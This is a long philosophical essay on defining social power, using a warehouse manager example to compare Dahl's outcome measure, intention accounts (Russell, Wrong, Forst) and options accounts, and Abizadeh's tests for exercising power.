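# Defining social power: outcomes, intentions and control over options

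## What a claim about power has to specify

Social power is the ability of people, groups and organisations to affect what happens among other people, often by affecting what those people do. Philosophers, sociologists and political scientists have argued about its definition since at least Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century without settling it, partly because a sentence like "the bank has power over the government" can mean several things. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the sentence is true.

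Suppose Ana manages a warehouse and wants Ben, who works there, to take Saturday shifts. Ben works 20% of Saturdays when she doesn't ask him and 70% when she does. Ana also sets next month's rota, so she decides which shifts he gets and how pleasant his weeks will be, though nothing suggests that she has ever threatened anyone. Three people might agree that Ana has power over Ben but mean different things by it. The first might say so because her asking changes what he does. The second might say so because she wants him there on Saturdays and usually gets what she wants. The third might ignore the asking and point to the rota, because it lets Ana influence what happens to Ben if he refuses. If another manager took over the rota and Ben kept agreeing out of friendliness, the third person would have to change their answer, but the first would not.

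### The parts of the claim

The statement "Ana has power over Ben" leaves out too much to be checked. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl made the same objection to the statement that the US President has power over Congress, which he thought had some meaning but was not very useful. A fuller statement gives the base of the power (the resources behind it), the means by which the holder uses those resources, the amount of power, and its scope (the matters on which the other party responds). In the warehouse example, Ana, who controls the rota, can raise the probability that Ben works on a Saturday from 20% to 70% by asking him. Dahl measures the amount of power by the difference between two such probabilities.

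It is easy to misidentify who holds power. Dahl allows roles and offices as holders alongside individuals and groups. Ana's power came with her job if her successor also gets 70%, but it was her own if Ben was repaying her for a favour. Dahl also imagines a corporation whose president announces new policies and always secures the compliance of his top officials. The head of the sales department had suggested every one of those policies to him first, so an observer who saw only the announcements would wrongly name the president as the holder.

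People leave out scope more often than anything else. Ana's power over Ben's Saturdays doesn't imply power over his vote or his choice of friends. Powers with different scopes may also have no common scale. Dahl compares his own power to bring ten students to a Friday examination, which almost never fails, with the power of the New Haven police to stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the limit. He thinks we can't say who has more power unless somebody first decides how to weigh examinations against parking. Baumann and Cramer, in *Power over the Minds of Others*, are just as wary of adding up a person's particular powers into an overall total. So anyone who calls one person more powerful than another has to specify the matter or state how they weigh different matters against each other.

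### Resources and occasions

What people own or what title they hold is not enough to establish how much power they have. Dahl calls this base of power "inert" because it changes nobody's behaviour until somebody exploits it, and whether exploiting it works depends on the other person. Suppose a millionaire offers Ben a month's wages for each Saturday shift, but Ben keeps Saturday as a sabbath and will not work it at any price. The money gives the millionaire no power over Ben on this matter. Or suppose a new company rule fixes the rota by seniority and leaves Ana only to type it up. She keeps her title but can no longer make Ben's weeks better or worse. Similarly, an officer with a large arsenal may be unable to clear a square if the soldiers refuse to fire.

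Resources are still useful as evidence of power. In *Basics of Studying Power*, the sociologist Domhoff treats wealth as a visible sign of power, not as power itself, and warns that people in leading positions sometimes have only formal authority. He recommends using several signs (who benefits, who governs, who wins disputes, who has a reputation for power) and trusting the result most when they agree. Iris Marion Young had a deeper objection to equating resources with power, which Amy Allen reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). Young argued that if we picture power as something people hold in larger or smaller amounts, we lose sight of the relation between them and the institutions around it. Ana can reward or punish Ben with shifts only because there is an employment contract, a rota that other people follow and a company that backs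 her decisions.

It is also misleading to confuse power with its exercise, meaning its use on a particular occasion. Suppose Ana goes on leave for August and asks Ben for nothing. An observer who counted only requests and responses would have to report that she lost her power for the month and then regained it. It is more natural to say that she had it all along and did not use it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, compares power to the capacity to play music, which we can observe only when someone plays but which is distinct from playing. He traces this kind of complaint, now known as the "exercise fallacy", through the critics of Dahl, who thought that his definition applied only where someone visibly used power. Steven Lukes, one of those critics, later wrote that power is a potentiality "that may never be actualized".

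Young disagreed. Following Michel Foucault, she held that power exists only in action, in processes that people keep going. Her caution has some merit, because an ability that nobody has ever used is hard to verify and easy to claim. But that is a problem about evidence, and evidence about unused abilities does exist, such as Ben's earlier Saturdays or the way Ana's requests have gone with other workers. Young's view leads to the odd result about August, unless she counts the running of the warehouse itself as one long exercise of Ana's power. That would reintroduce, in different terms, the distinction between having power and using it.

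### Power-to and power-over

Ana can get the warehouse staffed on Saturdays, and she can get Ben in particular to come in. The first is an example of power-to, an agent's ability to bring something about, whether or not other agents are involved. The second is an example of power-over, a relation in which one agent can affect or direct another. Having more ability than someone else is not the same as having power over them. As Baumann and Cramer remark, you may sing better than I do without having any power over me.

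Theorists disagree about whether power-over is simply a kind of power-to. Peter Morriss defines power as a capacity "to effect outcomes", a definition that *The Grammar of Social Power* (Abizadeh 2023) takes as the model of its tradition. Morriss gives priority to power-to, because if Ana has power over Ben, there must be something she has the power to do, namely to get him to work. Parietti says that power over somebody that is not power to do, obtain or prevent anything is no power at all. Allen also treats power-over as a particular capacity, and she adds that the two labels refer to features of a situation that we can distinguish in analysis, not to two types of power. Lukes argued in 1974 that talk of power-to hides the conflict that makes power worth studying, but in 2005 he accepted the priority of power-to. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg maintain that power-to and power-over are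 different concepts.

In *Power to and power over* (2012), Pamela Pansardi attacks the distinction from the other side, arguing that power-to is a social relation too. Ana's ability to staff a Saturday depends on people turning up and on the company honouring her rota, and little of it would remain without them. Pansardi holds that both expressions "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in *Conversation analysis and power*) and name two aspects of a single concept of social power. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that we depend on one another but calls this a substantive point, not a conceptual one. It is true of how people live, but it does not change the meaning of "power" as an ability. A later review, *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017), found the exchange inconclusive and proposed a position in between.

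Morriss seems to be right about meaning. A castaway who can light a fire has the power to do so, even though no one else is involved. The warehouse gives another reason to distinguish power-to from power-over, even where everything depends on other people. If six casual workers are eager for Saturday shifts, Ana can staff the day whatever Ben does, but that doesn't show whether she can get Ben to work. If the loading doors jam, she may still be able to bring Ben in but be unable to open for business. The two claims need different evidence, and either can be true while the other is false. Pansardi's argument remains useful as a warning about workplaces and governments, where a person's power-to nearly always depends on other people.

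### Domination

Having power over someone is also different from dominating them. Some theories define domination as illegitimate power over someone, others as unchecked power. Haugaard (2020) observes in *The four dimensions of power* that everyday speech tends to equate power with its malign form. Lukes made harm part of his 1974 definition, on which one party exercises power over another by affecting them in a way contrary to their interests. By 2005 he allowed that some power over others is harmless or even benefits them.

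The example of a basketball coach shows why he had to concede. She decides who plays, makes the team run when they would rather sit down, and leaves out anyone who skips practice. She has power over her players, and those who want to win may be glad of it. Allen reserves "domination" for constraints on people's choices that work against their interests. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* (Zheng, 2022) uses Allen's scheme but refers to unjust harm instead. The two criteria are not quite equivalent, because a judge who fairly fines a smuggler acts against the smuggler's interests without doing him an injustice.

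Theorists also disagree about whether domination requires anyone to behave badly. McCammon's (2018) entry on domination in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* lists this among the main points in dispute. Some hold that having power with a certain structure is enough, while others hold that domination is an exercise or an abuse of power. Suppose Ana shares out the weekends fairly, but nobody can appeal against her rota. She may dominate Ben on the first view but not on the second. On either view, showing that she has power over him does not by itself give grounds for a complaint against her.

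### Three families of definition

Most definitions of power over others belong to one of three families, or mix them.

- On an **outcome account**, power is the ability to make a difference to what happens, including what others do; in Dahl's version, A has power over B so far as A can get B to do something "that B would not otherwise do".
- On an **intention account**, an effect counts as power only if the agent intends it or can produce it by intending it; Bertrand Russell's formula of 1938 was "the ability to produce intended effects", which the sociologist Dennis Wrong later narrowed to intended and foreseen effects on other people.
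- On an **options account**, A has power over B when A controls the choice situation in which B acts, meaning the actions open to B with the cost and result attached to each; Wartenberg is its best-known advocate.

Max Weber's definition, probably the most influential, does not fit neatly into any of these accounts. Weber defines power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The reference to the actor's will suggests an intention account, but the mention of resistance adds a test of strength that Russell's formula lacks. How much resistance matters depends partly on the translation. Baumann and Cramer point out that the English omits the German word *auch*, and that "even despite resistance" might be more faithful. With "even" restored, it is enough that the actor would prevail if somebody resisted. Ben may be reluctant on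 some of the Saturdays when he agrees, and on others he may want the overtime. The 70% figure does not distinguish between them. If power requires Ana to overcome actual resistance, only the reluctant Saturdays count.

Abizadeh thinks Weber did lasting damage by conflating power over people with power despite their resistance, because later writers concluded that all social power is power over others and missed the power an agent has through other people's help. Abizadeh therefore defines an agent's social power, within a given social structure, as the capacity to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition is too broad because it makes every power of an agent a social one.

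### How to test a definition

A definition of power should first fit the clear cases. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert tests Rainer Forst's theory this way. For Forst, A has power over B when A can intentionally move B by shaping the reasons on which B thinks and acts. On this view, a threat of prison is an exercise of power, but actual imprisonment is more likely a sign that power has broken down. Gilabert replies that dictators acquire rifles and cells partly to use them, and that a threat of prison works only on someone who believes the threatener has the power to imprison him. The counterexample is strong, but Gilabert concedes that ordinary usage alone cannot decide between definitions, because people use the word in conflicting ways.

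A definition should also leave room for factual disagreement. If "power" meant success in open disputes, the definition would rule out, without any investigation, the suggestion that a mining company runs a town by keeping certain disputes from arising. Gilabert asks that a definition leave such questions to investigation while being determinate enough to exclude some things. These demands are in tension, because a definition broad enough to accommodate every theory of who rules and how would exclude hardly anything.

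A definition of power can also be judged by how useful it is for a stated purpose. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, names three purposes that a concept of power serves: working out how to fulfil our aims, assigning responsibility and blame, and judging a society by its power structure. The company's owner, planning for a busy December, needs to predict how many Saturdays Ben will work if Ana asks. A tribunal hearing a grievance from Ben needs to know what Ana was trying to do. A legislator wondering whether shift workers depend too heavily on their managers will look at who controls the rota and whether anyone can appeal, and may not consider Ana's requests at all. One definition is unlikely to serve all three purposes equally well.

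Parietti distrusts this approach. He thinks the habit of building concepts for some further end is one reason nobody has yet produced a sound definition of power, and he finds the familiar definitions circular. To say that A has power if A *can* get B to do something is to say that A has power if A has the power to do it. This is correct as a point about analysis, and the circularity would matter a great deal to someone who had no idea of ability. It matters much less for deciding whether Ana has power over Ben, because we already know how to find out whether people can do things, by watching them try and by asking what would happen if they did.

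### Whether a definition can be neutral

The political scientist Colin Hay wanted a purely analytic concept of power, so that people of opposed politics could "share a common analysis" of who has it and still disagree about whether its use is legitimate. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) argue that no such concept exists, because every conception of power is "normatively loaded", interpreted from some moral and political viewpoint, including those that social scientists offer as purely technical. As evidence they cite Keith Dowding's definition, under which owners of capital who get what they want without acting for it are often lucky rather than powerful. They argue that this seemingly technical classification removes inequality from the realm of laws and political choices, and so closes off questions that citizens have reason to ask. Elsewhere Lukes suggests that power relations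 shape how we think about power, and that this may help them persist.

Defenders of neutrality can point to definitions that contain no moral terms. Gilabert calls Forst's account evaluatively neutral because it concerns the reasons that actually move people, good or bad, and covers both honest argument and manipulation. On Gilabert's own definition, agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. He offers this definition for both description and moral criticism.

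The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lukes and Haglund make a good case that the choice of a definition reflects what the chooser cares about and steers attention accordingly, but this doesn't mean that applying the definition takes a moral judgement. The company's owner and a union organiser would get the same answer if they checked whether Ben works 70% of the Saturdays when Ana asks him to. Lukes's 1974 definition does require a moral judgement, because nobody can say whether Ana affects Ben contrary to his interests without a view of what his interests are. So Hay's hope is reasonable for some definitions and not for others. But agreement may be worth little to the organiser if the owner chose the definition. For example, if they settle on a definition that counts only requests and responses, they will agree about the 70% without ever discussing the rota.

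## Testing whether an agent can change what happens

Outcome accounts test whether A has power by comparing what happens when A acts with what would happen if A did not. Dahl illustrated the idea with two cases. If a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right, and they all do, we wouldn't say he has power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who orders the same traffic to turn down a side road does have power over it.

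### Dahl's formula

Dahl turned this comparison into a subtraction. Let w be something A might do and x something B might do in response. The amount of A's power over B, for that response and by that means, is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

where M stands for *Macht*, the German for power. If w is Ana's asking and x is Ben's working on a Saturday, then M = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The highest possible value is 1, where B always does x when A acts and never does it otherwise. At 0, A's action makes no difference. The value can also fall below 0. If Dahl's son would have stayed at home on Saturday morning, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, then M is −1. Dahl calls this "negative power" and admits that we don't ordinarily think of it as power at all.

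The amount of power measured depends on the means the agent uses. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely recommends the book, the chance stays at 1% and M is 0. If he threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99% and M is 0.98. In the same way, the figure of 0.5 measures only what Ana can do by asking. She might do better by offering Ben his Sundays off, or worse by shouting at him.

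Dahl also requires A's action to come before B's response. If Ben told a colleague on Thursday that he was coming in, Ana's request on Friday can't be the reason. There also has to be some connection between the two people. If Ana sent her request to a wrong number, it did not bring Ben in. Dahl leaves "connection" undefined, but he values the condition because it lets a researcher discard many supposed power relations early. Timing can be just as informative. He thought a dated record of when each Soviet leader took a position would show a good deal about who was running the country.

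Dahl's formula doesn't require A to secure B's act, though his statement that A can "get" B to do something may suggest that it does. Ben still stays at home on three Saturdays in ten when Ana asks him to come, but her asking makes his coming more probable, which is enough to satisfy the formula. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Dahl's power and republican freedom* (2008), thinks that Dahl's analysis needs a few fairly minor corrections and also has to be extended. On his view, neither the exercise of power nor its effects have to be "punctual" (happening at a particular moment). For example, Ana might monitor the Saturday numbers and step in only when they look low, which is hard to represent as a single act w.

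Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a form of causation, though many of his colleagues addressed it. *Social Power and Social Causation* (Braham, 2008) lists theorists from Hobbes onwards, including Dahl, who saw close similarities between having power and being able to cause something. The question is hard to avoid in practice. Suppose Ana asks Ben to come in only in weeks when she has heard that his football match is off. He would have come in on most of those Saturdays anyway, so the records could show 70% and 20% even if her asking changed nothing. The subtraction measures power only if everything else is the same whether or not she asks. Dahl makes this assumption explicitly about Jones, but it isn't part of the formula. From here on, 70% and 20% are what Ben would do with and without the request, other things being equal.

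### Ranking the senators

In 1956 Dahl, James March and D. Nasatir tried to measure power in the US Senate. They chose the 34 senators who had held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 and took their votes from the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*. They ranked the senators separately on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy. Dahl insisted on separate rankings because an earlier study had not distinguished between issues. Its researcher had asked leaders in a large Southern city which ten people, from a list of forty, they would choose to decide on "a project", and had concluded that a small group stood at the top of a pyramid. Because the question did not specify whether the project concerned taxes, schools or bringing in new industry, the answers could not show whether the same people mattered on all three.

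The ideal calculation needs three probabilities for each senator: that a bill passes when he works for it (p₁), when he works against it (p₂) and when he does nothing (p₃). His power as a supporter is p₁ − p₃ and his power as an opponent is p₃ − p₂. Adding the two cancels p₃ and leaves p₁ − p₂. This was convenient because nobody had systematically recorded what senators did before a vote, let alone when they did nothing. The researchers had only the votes, so they treated a vote for a bill as a sign that the senator had worked for it.

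In the end, the researchers compared senators in pairs, asking how much each man's position changed a bill's chances while the other's stayed fixed. In the ordinary case, Senator George ranks above Senator Knowland if bills passed more often when George was for them and Knowland against than when their positions were reversed. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy.

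George, Hoey and Maybank were in the top group on both taxes and foreign policy, while Langer and Butler of Nebraska were in the bottom group on both. Byrd and Millikin, who had sat on the Finance Committee for at least five years, ranked high on taxes and low on foreign policy. Dahl thought the results roughly matched what people already knew about the Senate.

But Dahl also saw that the method could give a top ranking to someone with no influence. A senator could take no position in advance, guess how the majority will vote and vote the same way. If he always guesses correctly, the outcome always matches his vote. Dahl calls him a chameleon and points out that the Senate has power over him. A "satellite" is a chameleon who copies one powerful colleague. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey copied George, but if Hoey did, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anyone.

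Dahl regarded this as a data problem. If we knew which senators were chameleons, we could treat their votes as having no effect and leave them out. But identifying them would require observing what senators did before each vote, and researchers could seldom get those observations for past sessions. So the ranking is decent evidence of who tended to be on the winning side, but much weaker evidence of who caused the wins.

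Dahl ends his paper with a dialogue in which a strict "operationalist" proposes giving up the general concept of power and speaking only of particular measurements, such as Power 1 and Power 2. His opponent replies that the concept gives us a standard for seeing what is wrong with each measurement. The chameleon's case supports this reply, because we can recognise his high score as a mistake only if we already know that it was meant to measure what he could change.

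### From actions to wants

In *Toward a theory of social power*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972) starts with what the agent wants rather than with an action. In the simplest form of his test, A has power over whether something happens when it would happen if A wanted it to and would not happen if A wanted it not to. The idea is related to Hobbes's 1651 definition of power, quoted by Abizadeh, as the "means, to obtain some future apparent Good".

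Both halves of the test matter. Suppose a farmer owns a rainmaking machine, an example Abizadeh takes from the literature on Goldman. On a day that would otherwise be dry, she can make it rain or leave it dry, so she controls whether it rains. On a day when it is going to rain anyway, she gets rain if she wants it but can't have a dry day, so she doesn't control whether it rains. Ana's position is more like the farmer's on the dry day. If she wants Ben there on Saturday, she asks and he comes 70% of the time, and if she wants him to stay away, she leaves him off the rota.

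This approach has some advantages over Dahl's. It gives a sensible answer about Ana's August holiday, because we only need to know what would happen if she wanted Ben to come in. It also leaves the choice of means to her, so we don't have to calculate separate figures for asking, bribing and threatening.

But people who want something may still go about it badly. Suppose Ben would work any Saturday in return for his Sundays off, but this never occurs to Ana, or she is too shy to ask him. In either case she could want Ben there and not get him, even though a bolder or better-informed manager in the same job would succeed. The simple test then implies that Ana lacks the power. That is the right answer for the owner, who needs to know how many people will turn up under Ana, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know what a manager in her position can do.

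Gilabert asks instead whether the agent can voluntarily determine if the outcome occurs. He defines this ability relative to the circumstances, and the agent can have power over another person, an object or herself. So Ana can have power over Ben, the loading doors and her own temper. Power also comes in degrees, because an agent may be more or less able to determine the outcome. The agent must exercise power voluntarily but need not do so consciously.

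Gilabert's condition is in one way more demanding than Goldman's. If Ben adores Ana and learns from her colleagues what she would like, she may get what she wants without choosing anything. She could then pass Goldman's test, which is about wants, but it's doubtful that she has voluntarily determined what Ben does, as Gilabert requires.

### Effects that aren't power

A man takes out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief who sees the wallet robs him. By showing his wallet, the man got the thief to do something the thief would not otherwise have done. His action came before the robbery and was clearly connected to it, and M is close to 1. But it would be absurd to say he exercised power over the thief.

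Abizadeh gives this example together with another, in which a would-be leader orders people to march and they loudly refuse. If x is marching, M is 0, which seems correct. But if x is loudly refusing, M is close to 1, since nobody would have shouted a refusal without the order. Marching seems the natural choice for x, presumably because she wanted them to march. Dahl says that his measure is independent of A's intentions and that researchers decide which responses count as positive. He adds that the actors' intentions will often guide that decision, so the leader's aims may already affect the measure through the choice of x.

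A better reply is to say openly that power is the ability to get what one might want. Abizadeh does this in the first of his three tests for the exercise of power, which requires that the agent welcome the outcome. The almsgiver didn't want to be robbed, so he did not exercise power when he was robbed. Abizadeh adds that he did *have* the power to get himself robbed, since he could have brought it about if he had wanted to. An undercover police officer who shows his wallet to a known mugger uses that power. Similarly, if the leader had wanted an excuse to resign, she could have ordered the march so that they would refuse.

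This reply deals with both cases, but it means that we can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether someone has exercised power. The almsgiver and the police officer make the same movement and get the same response. A researcher with a complete record of who did what, and of what would have happened otherwise, would still have to find out what the almsgiver and the officer wanted. The reply also excludes some very large effects. Suppose Ana designs a rota so badly that half the staff resign, though she didn't want them to. She has changed many people's lives and may well be to blame, but on this view she didn't exercise power in driving them out.

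That isn't a good reason to reject the reply, because we can still say that she caused the resignations. The drawback affects only claims about the exercise of power. We don't need to know what Ana actually wants to decide whether she *has* power over Ben's Saturdays, because we can ask what would happen if she wanted him there.

### Shared causes

Three assassins have tied up a victim in the boot of a car, which they mean to push over a cliff. None of them can move it alone, but any two can. All three push and the victim dies. If any one of them had stood back, the other two would still have pushed the car over. The subtraction therefore gives 0 for each assassin when the other two push, even though together they killed the victim.

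Suppose, similarly, that a Saturday shift at the warehouse becomes compulsory if two of the three managers sign for it, and all three, including Ana, sign. No single signature was decisive, because the other two were enough. But it would be strange to say that no manager exercised any power over Ben's weekend.

Abizadeh draws on a test from the law of causation. An act plays a causal role if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, where all the conditions in the set were actually present. The test has an easy application to the first assassin:

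- The pushes of the first and second assassins are enough to move the car. Without the first, the second's push is not enough, so the first is necessary to this set.
- The pushes of the first and third are also enough, and again the first is necessary.
- The pushes of the second and third are enough without him.

The first assassin's push is therefore a necessary element of two of the three pairs, and Abizadeh calls it a partial cause. If only one assassin could reach the victim, her shot would be an element of every sufficient set, making it a full cause. He concludes that Dahl is wrong to require that B "would not otherwise" have acted, because a person can exercise power together with others even when they could not have prevented the outcome alone.

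Dahl's defenders could also reply that the figure of 0 assumes the other two push. Before the night in question, we might not know what they will do. If each is as likely to push as not, and they decide independently, the car goes over with probability 3/4 if the first assassin pushes and 1/4 if he doesn't, so M is 0.5. Some indices of voting power rest on a similar calculation, although Abizadeh's own index, described in *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, also gives credit for partial efficacy. Calculating M this way is a reasonable measure of what the first assassin was able to contribute. But it doesn't help with what happened on the night, when the others did push. For that we need something like the test of necessary elements.

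This test can wrongly count something as a cause. Suppose one assassin gives the victim a fatal poison, but a second assassin shoots him dead before it takes effect. The poison was enough to kill him, so it passes the test as the only element of a sufficient set, even though it didn't kill him. Abizadeh accepts that a full test of causation must add some condition to exclude factors like the poison when another cause produces the outcome first, but he leaves open which condition that should be.

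Abizadeh still counts the poisoner as having exercised power. She wanted the victim dead and made sure of it, so he says that she effected the death without causing it. He says the same about the farmer who was ready to switch on her machine but found that it was already raining. Even though she left the machine idle, her crops were safe whatever the weather did, whereas a neighbour without a machine merely got lucky with the rain. One objection is that the poisoner could not ensure that *she* killed the victim. Abizadeh agrees, but replies that this matters only if she wanted to be the killer. Gilabert's definition allows for this distinction because it lets an outcome include the process that leads to it. "The victim is dead" and "the victim is dead by her hand" are different outcomes, and the poisoner had secured only the first.

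It is also unclear how small a share of power can be. If a hundred people push a car that any two could move, 4,950 different pairs would be enough, and each person belongs to 99 of them, or 2%. Adding more people makes the share smaller but never reduces it to zero. Saying that each of a hundred people exercised a little power seems better than saying that nobody did. But the test doesn't establish that a person's share of the pairs is the right measure of their power, or when a share becomes too small to mention. Abizadeh says only that causation can come in degrees and doesn't commit to a particular scale.

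### The baseline

Now suppose Ben starts to enjoy Saturdays. He works 95% of them when Ana says nothing and 97% when she asks, so M falls from 0.5 to 0.02. But Ana still runs the same rota and can do everything she could do before.

More forceful methods don't solve the problem, because when Ben already comes 95% of the time, nothing Ana does could raise the probability by more than 0.05. Even a threat of dismissal that brought him in every Saturday would score lower than her polite request did when he was reluctant. Brian Barry, whose view Lukes and Haglund discuss, would call Ana lucky rather than powerful to the extent that Ben already wants what she wants. That may fairly describe this month's Saturdays, but it doesn't explain why her control of the rota should count for less.

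Other outcome accounts have the same problem. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses the idea that power is the ability to restrict the range of outcomes. If Ben is almost certain to come anyway, Ana can do very little to restrict that range further.

The baseline also depends on third parties. Suppose Ana's deputy asks Ben whenever Ana doesn't, and is just as persuasive. Ben then comes 70% of the time either way, so Ana's M is 0. She would regain her power over Ben if the deputy were away. *Power in global governance* also objects to Dahl that the baseline, what B would otherwise do, may be unclear or unknown. If Ana has asked Ben every week since he joined, for example, there are no Saturdays without a request to use for comparison.

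Gilabert suggests wording the comparison more carefully to handle cases like the deputy's. Even if Ben would have come in without Ana, he would not have done so in *exactly the same way*, because her exercise of power produced the actual outcome. This wording avoids the false result about the deputy, but it makes the comparison too easy to pass. The drivers on the street corner also kept right in a slightly different way from usual, because they had just heard a man shout at them. To exclude him, we would first have to decide whether their driving came about through an exercise of power, which is what the comparison was supposed to help us decide.

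Dahl could accept the figure of 0.02. It is a correct answer to a narrow question, and the owner can learn from it that there is little point in Ana asking Ben about Saturdays. But it would be a mistake to report it as the amount of power Ana has over Ben.

I think the best reply is to compare two things Ana might want, as Goldman does, instead of comparing her action with her inaction. Ben comes with probability 0.97 if she wants him there, and 0 if she wants him to stay away, because she then leaves him off the rota. The difference is 0.97, so she again counts as having power over whether he works, regardless of what he would do if she did nothing. The same step let Dahl and his colleagues drop the "does nothing" case from the Senate study.

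However, most of the new figure of 0.97 comes from Ben's enthusiasm together with Ana's ability to keep him out, so it doesn't show that she could get him to come in against his inclinations. To find that out, we would have to ask what he would do if he were reluctant, and the answer depends on why. He might give in to a friendly request if he disliked early mornings, but would refuse a month's wages if he kept the sabbath. We have to choose which kind of reluctance to ask about, because the probabilities don't determine it.

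The two figures also leave out what Ana could do to the rest of Ben's week. Suppose she could respond to a refusal by assigning him a month of night shifts, but in the case where Ben loves working on Saturdays, he never refuses. Her ability to do this would then have almost no effect on how often he works on Saturdays, but he would still face the night shifts if he changed his mind.

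## Deciding whether the effect must be intended

Suppose Ana stops making the rota by hand and switches on a scheduling program. It fills Saturdays first with people who have entered no weekend commitments. Ben never got round to filling in the form, so he now has a shift every Saturday, with no way to swap and an automatic warning if he stays away. Ana didn't plan this for Ben, and because she no longer looks at the rota she hasn't noticed it. (A shift planner this simple has no intentions of its own, though more capable programs make that harder to judge.)

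On an outcome account, Ana has exercised a good deal of power. If Ben now turns up every week, Dahl's M is 0.8 for weeks when she would otherwise have left him alone and 0.3 for weeks when she would otherwise have asked him. Theorists who hold an intention account reject this conclusion.

Those who require intention do so mainly because nearly everyone affects other people all the time. The MIT lecture notes *Power* (2005) give the example of two neighbours with a hedge between their gardens. Whenever A comes out, B goes indoors. A behavioural scientist sees this and concludes that A has power over B, because A can send B inside whenever he likes. But A wasn't wearing his glasses and didn't know that B was there. The notes call A's effect on B "influence" and reserve "power" for intended effects.

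Another objection in the notes is that leaving out intention gives us effects without causes. That can't be right, because A's coming outside did cause B to go in. The scientist's account includes this cause but no purpose on A's part. The scientist's conclusion may also become true once he reports it, since A can then clear the next garden by stepping outside. Until then, A didn't know about the effect and so couldn't use it.

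### Russell, Wrong and Forst

Russell (1938), in *Power*, defined power as "the production of intended effects". Taken literally, this covers only power in use, so an heiress who could buy every newspaper in the country but wants almost nothing would have very little power. The usual fix is to define power as the *ability* to produce intended effects. Russell thought of power as a quantity. If two people want similar things, and one gets everything the other gets and more, that person has more power. But he saw that this comparison does not always work. If two artists both want to paint well and to be rich, and one paints well while the other gets rich, there is no way to say which has more power.

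Russell's definition includes effects on things as well as people, so painting a good picture counts as power. It excludes the short-sighted neighbour, the almsgiver who gets robbed, and Ana's effect on Ben's Saturdays.

Wrong's definition, which the MIT notes adopt, limits power to intended and foreseen effects on other people, so the painting no longer counts. "Intended and foreseen" could mean that an effect must be both, which would exclude someone who hopes for a result without any idea whether it will happen. Or it could mean that power covers intended effects and also effects that the agent foresees without aiming at them. An article on OpEdNews reads Wrong in the second way. On that reading, his definition still excludes effects that nobody anticipated, such as an overprotective mother's effect on her son's character. She may be responsible for how he turns out without having exercised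 power over it.

*Noumenal Power* (Forst 2015) defines power by how the effect comes about as well as by whether someone intended it. A exercises power by giving B a reason, which is why Forst calls power "noumenal", meaning "in thought". A sound argument, a seduction, a lie and a pointed gun all qualify, provided that B accepts them as reasons to act differently. In a passage that Gilabert quotes, Forst adds that A must intend the way B is moved, so that it is "not just a side effect".

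The intention requirement excludes a manager whose careless remark about the budget leads a colleague to look for another job, because he changed her reasons without meaning to. It also fits badly with some of Forst's own examples. He wants to cover people who conform almost blindly to ideas about what is proper for a woman, or what tradition demands of someone in their role. Often nobody in particular intends them to conform. In those cases Forst has to find someone who uses the tradition to move others, or accept that it shapes people's conduct without anyone exercising power over them.

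None of these definitions implies that Ana exercised power when Ben lost his Saturdays. But suppose Ben complains, and Ana learns what the program does. If she is pleased and leaves it running so that he keeps losing his Saturdays, she exercises power from then on by all three definitions. If she is sorry but keeps it because it saves her four hours a week, she foresees his lost Saturdays without intending them, which counts as power on the second reading of Wrong but not for Russell or Forst.

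### Effects that nobody aimed at

These definitions have difficulty with people who cause large effects while aiming at something else. Suppose a factory owner speeds up the line to fill an order, knowing that more workers will hurt their hands but not wanting them to. Russell's definition implies that she exercised power in filling the order but not in injuring the workers, who may find that hard to accept. The second reading of Wrong includes the injuries because she foresaw them. But if power requires foresight, people can reduce the power they exercise by avoiding knowledge of their effects on others, as the owner could by no longer reading the accident reports.

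Other cases involve people who don't care about results. Abizadeh describes a senior civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure, though her decisions affect many lives. He also imagines a fanatically devout tyrant whose only aim is to carry out his religious adviser's orders. The tyrant neither cares about his subjects nor considers what will happen to them, yet their well-being depends entirely on what he does. It would be strange to say that he exercises no power over their well-being.

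In Abizadeh's retelling of a case from White (1971), *Power and Intention*, a prime minister faces such uncertain circumstances that she can't reliably guess what any of her options would lead to, so she doesn't intend any particular consequence. She may not even have a general intention to advance her objectives, since she may be acting from habit, following a rule of thumb, or doing what she takes to be her procedural duty whatever comes of it. Abizadeh thinks it absurd to conclude that her high office gives her no power over what happens. White himself complained that the debate about intention exaggerates how far people reason out what they do.

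A defender of Russell can answer this in part. Real prime ministers can foresee a good deal, including that officials will carry out their orders. A prime minister who orders the ports to close intends them to close, and she exercises power over that even if she can't predict the effect on the price of bread. Similarly, a tyrant who obeys an order to shut the granaries intends them to shut. But this answer leaves out the price of bread and the famine, which are the effects most people would want to discuss.

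### Abizadeh's three tests

Abizadeh's proposal, published in December 2025, retains a connection with what the agent wants but doesn't require her to aim at every effect. An agent exercises power in bringing about an outcome if it passes three tests:

1. **The welcome test.** She favours the outcome, as the almsgiver did not favour the robbery.
2. **The intentional action test.** The outcome comes about by way of something she does intentionally. This sets aside passive power, where people get what they want without acting for it.
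3. **The linkage test.** Her favouring the outcome explains the intention behind her action.

The third test excludes happy accidents. Suppose Ana closes a loading bay to mend its door, and a rival's lorry cannot turn round and misses a delivery. Ana favours this outcome and caused it by an intentional action, but her favouring it had nothing to do with why she closed the bay.

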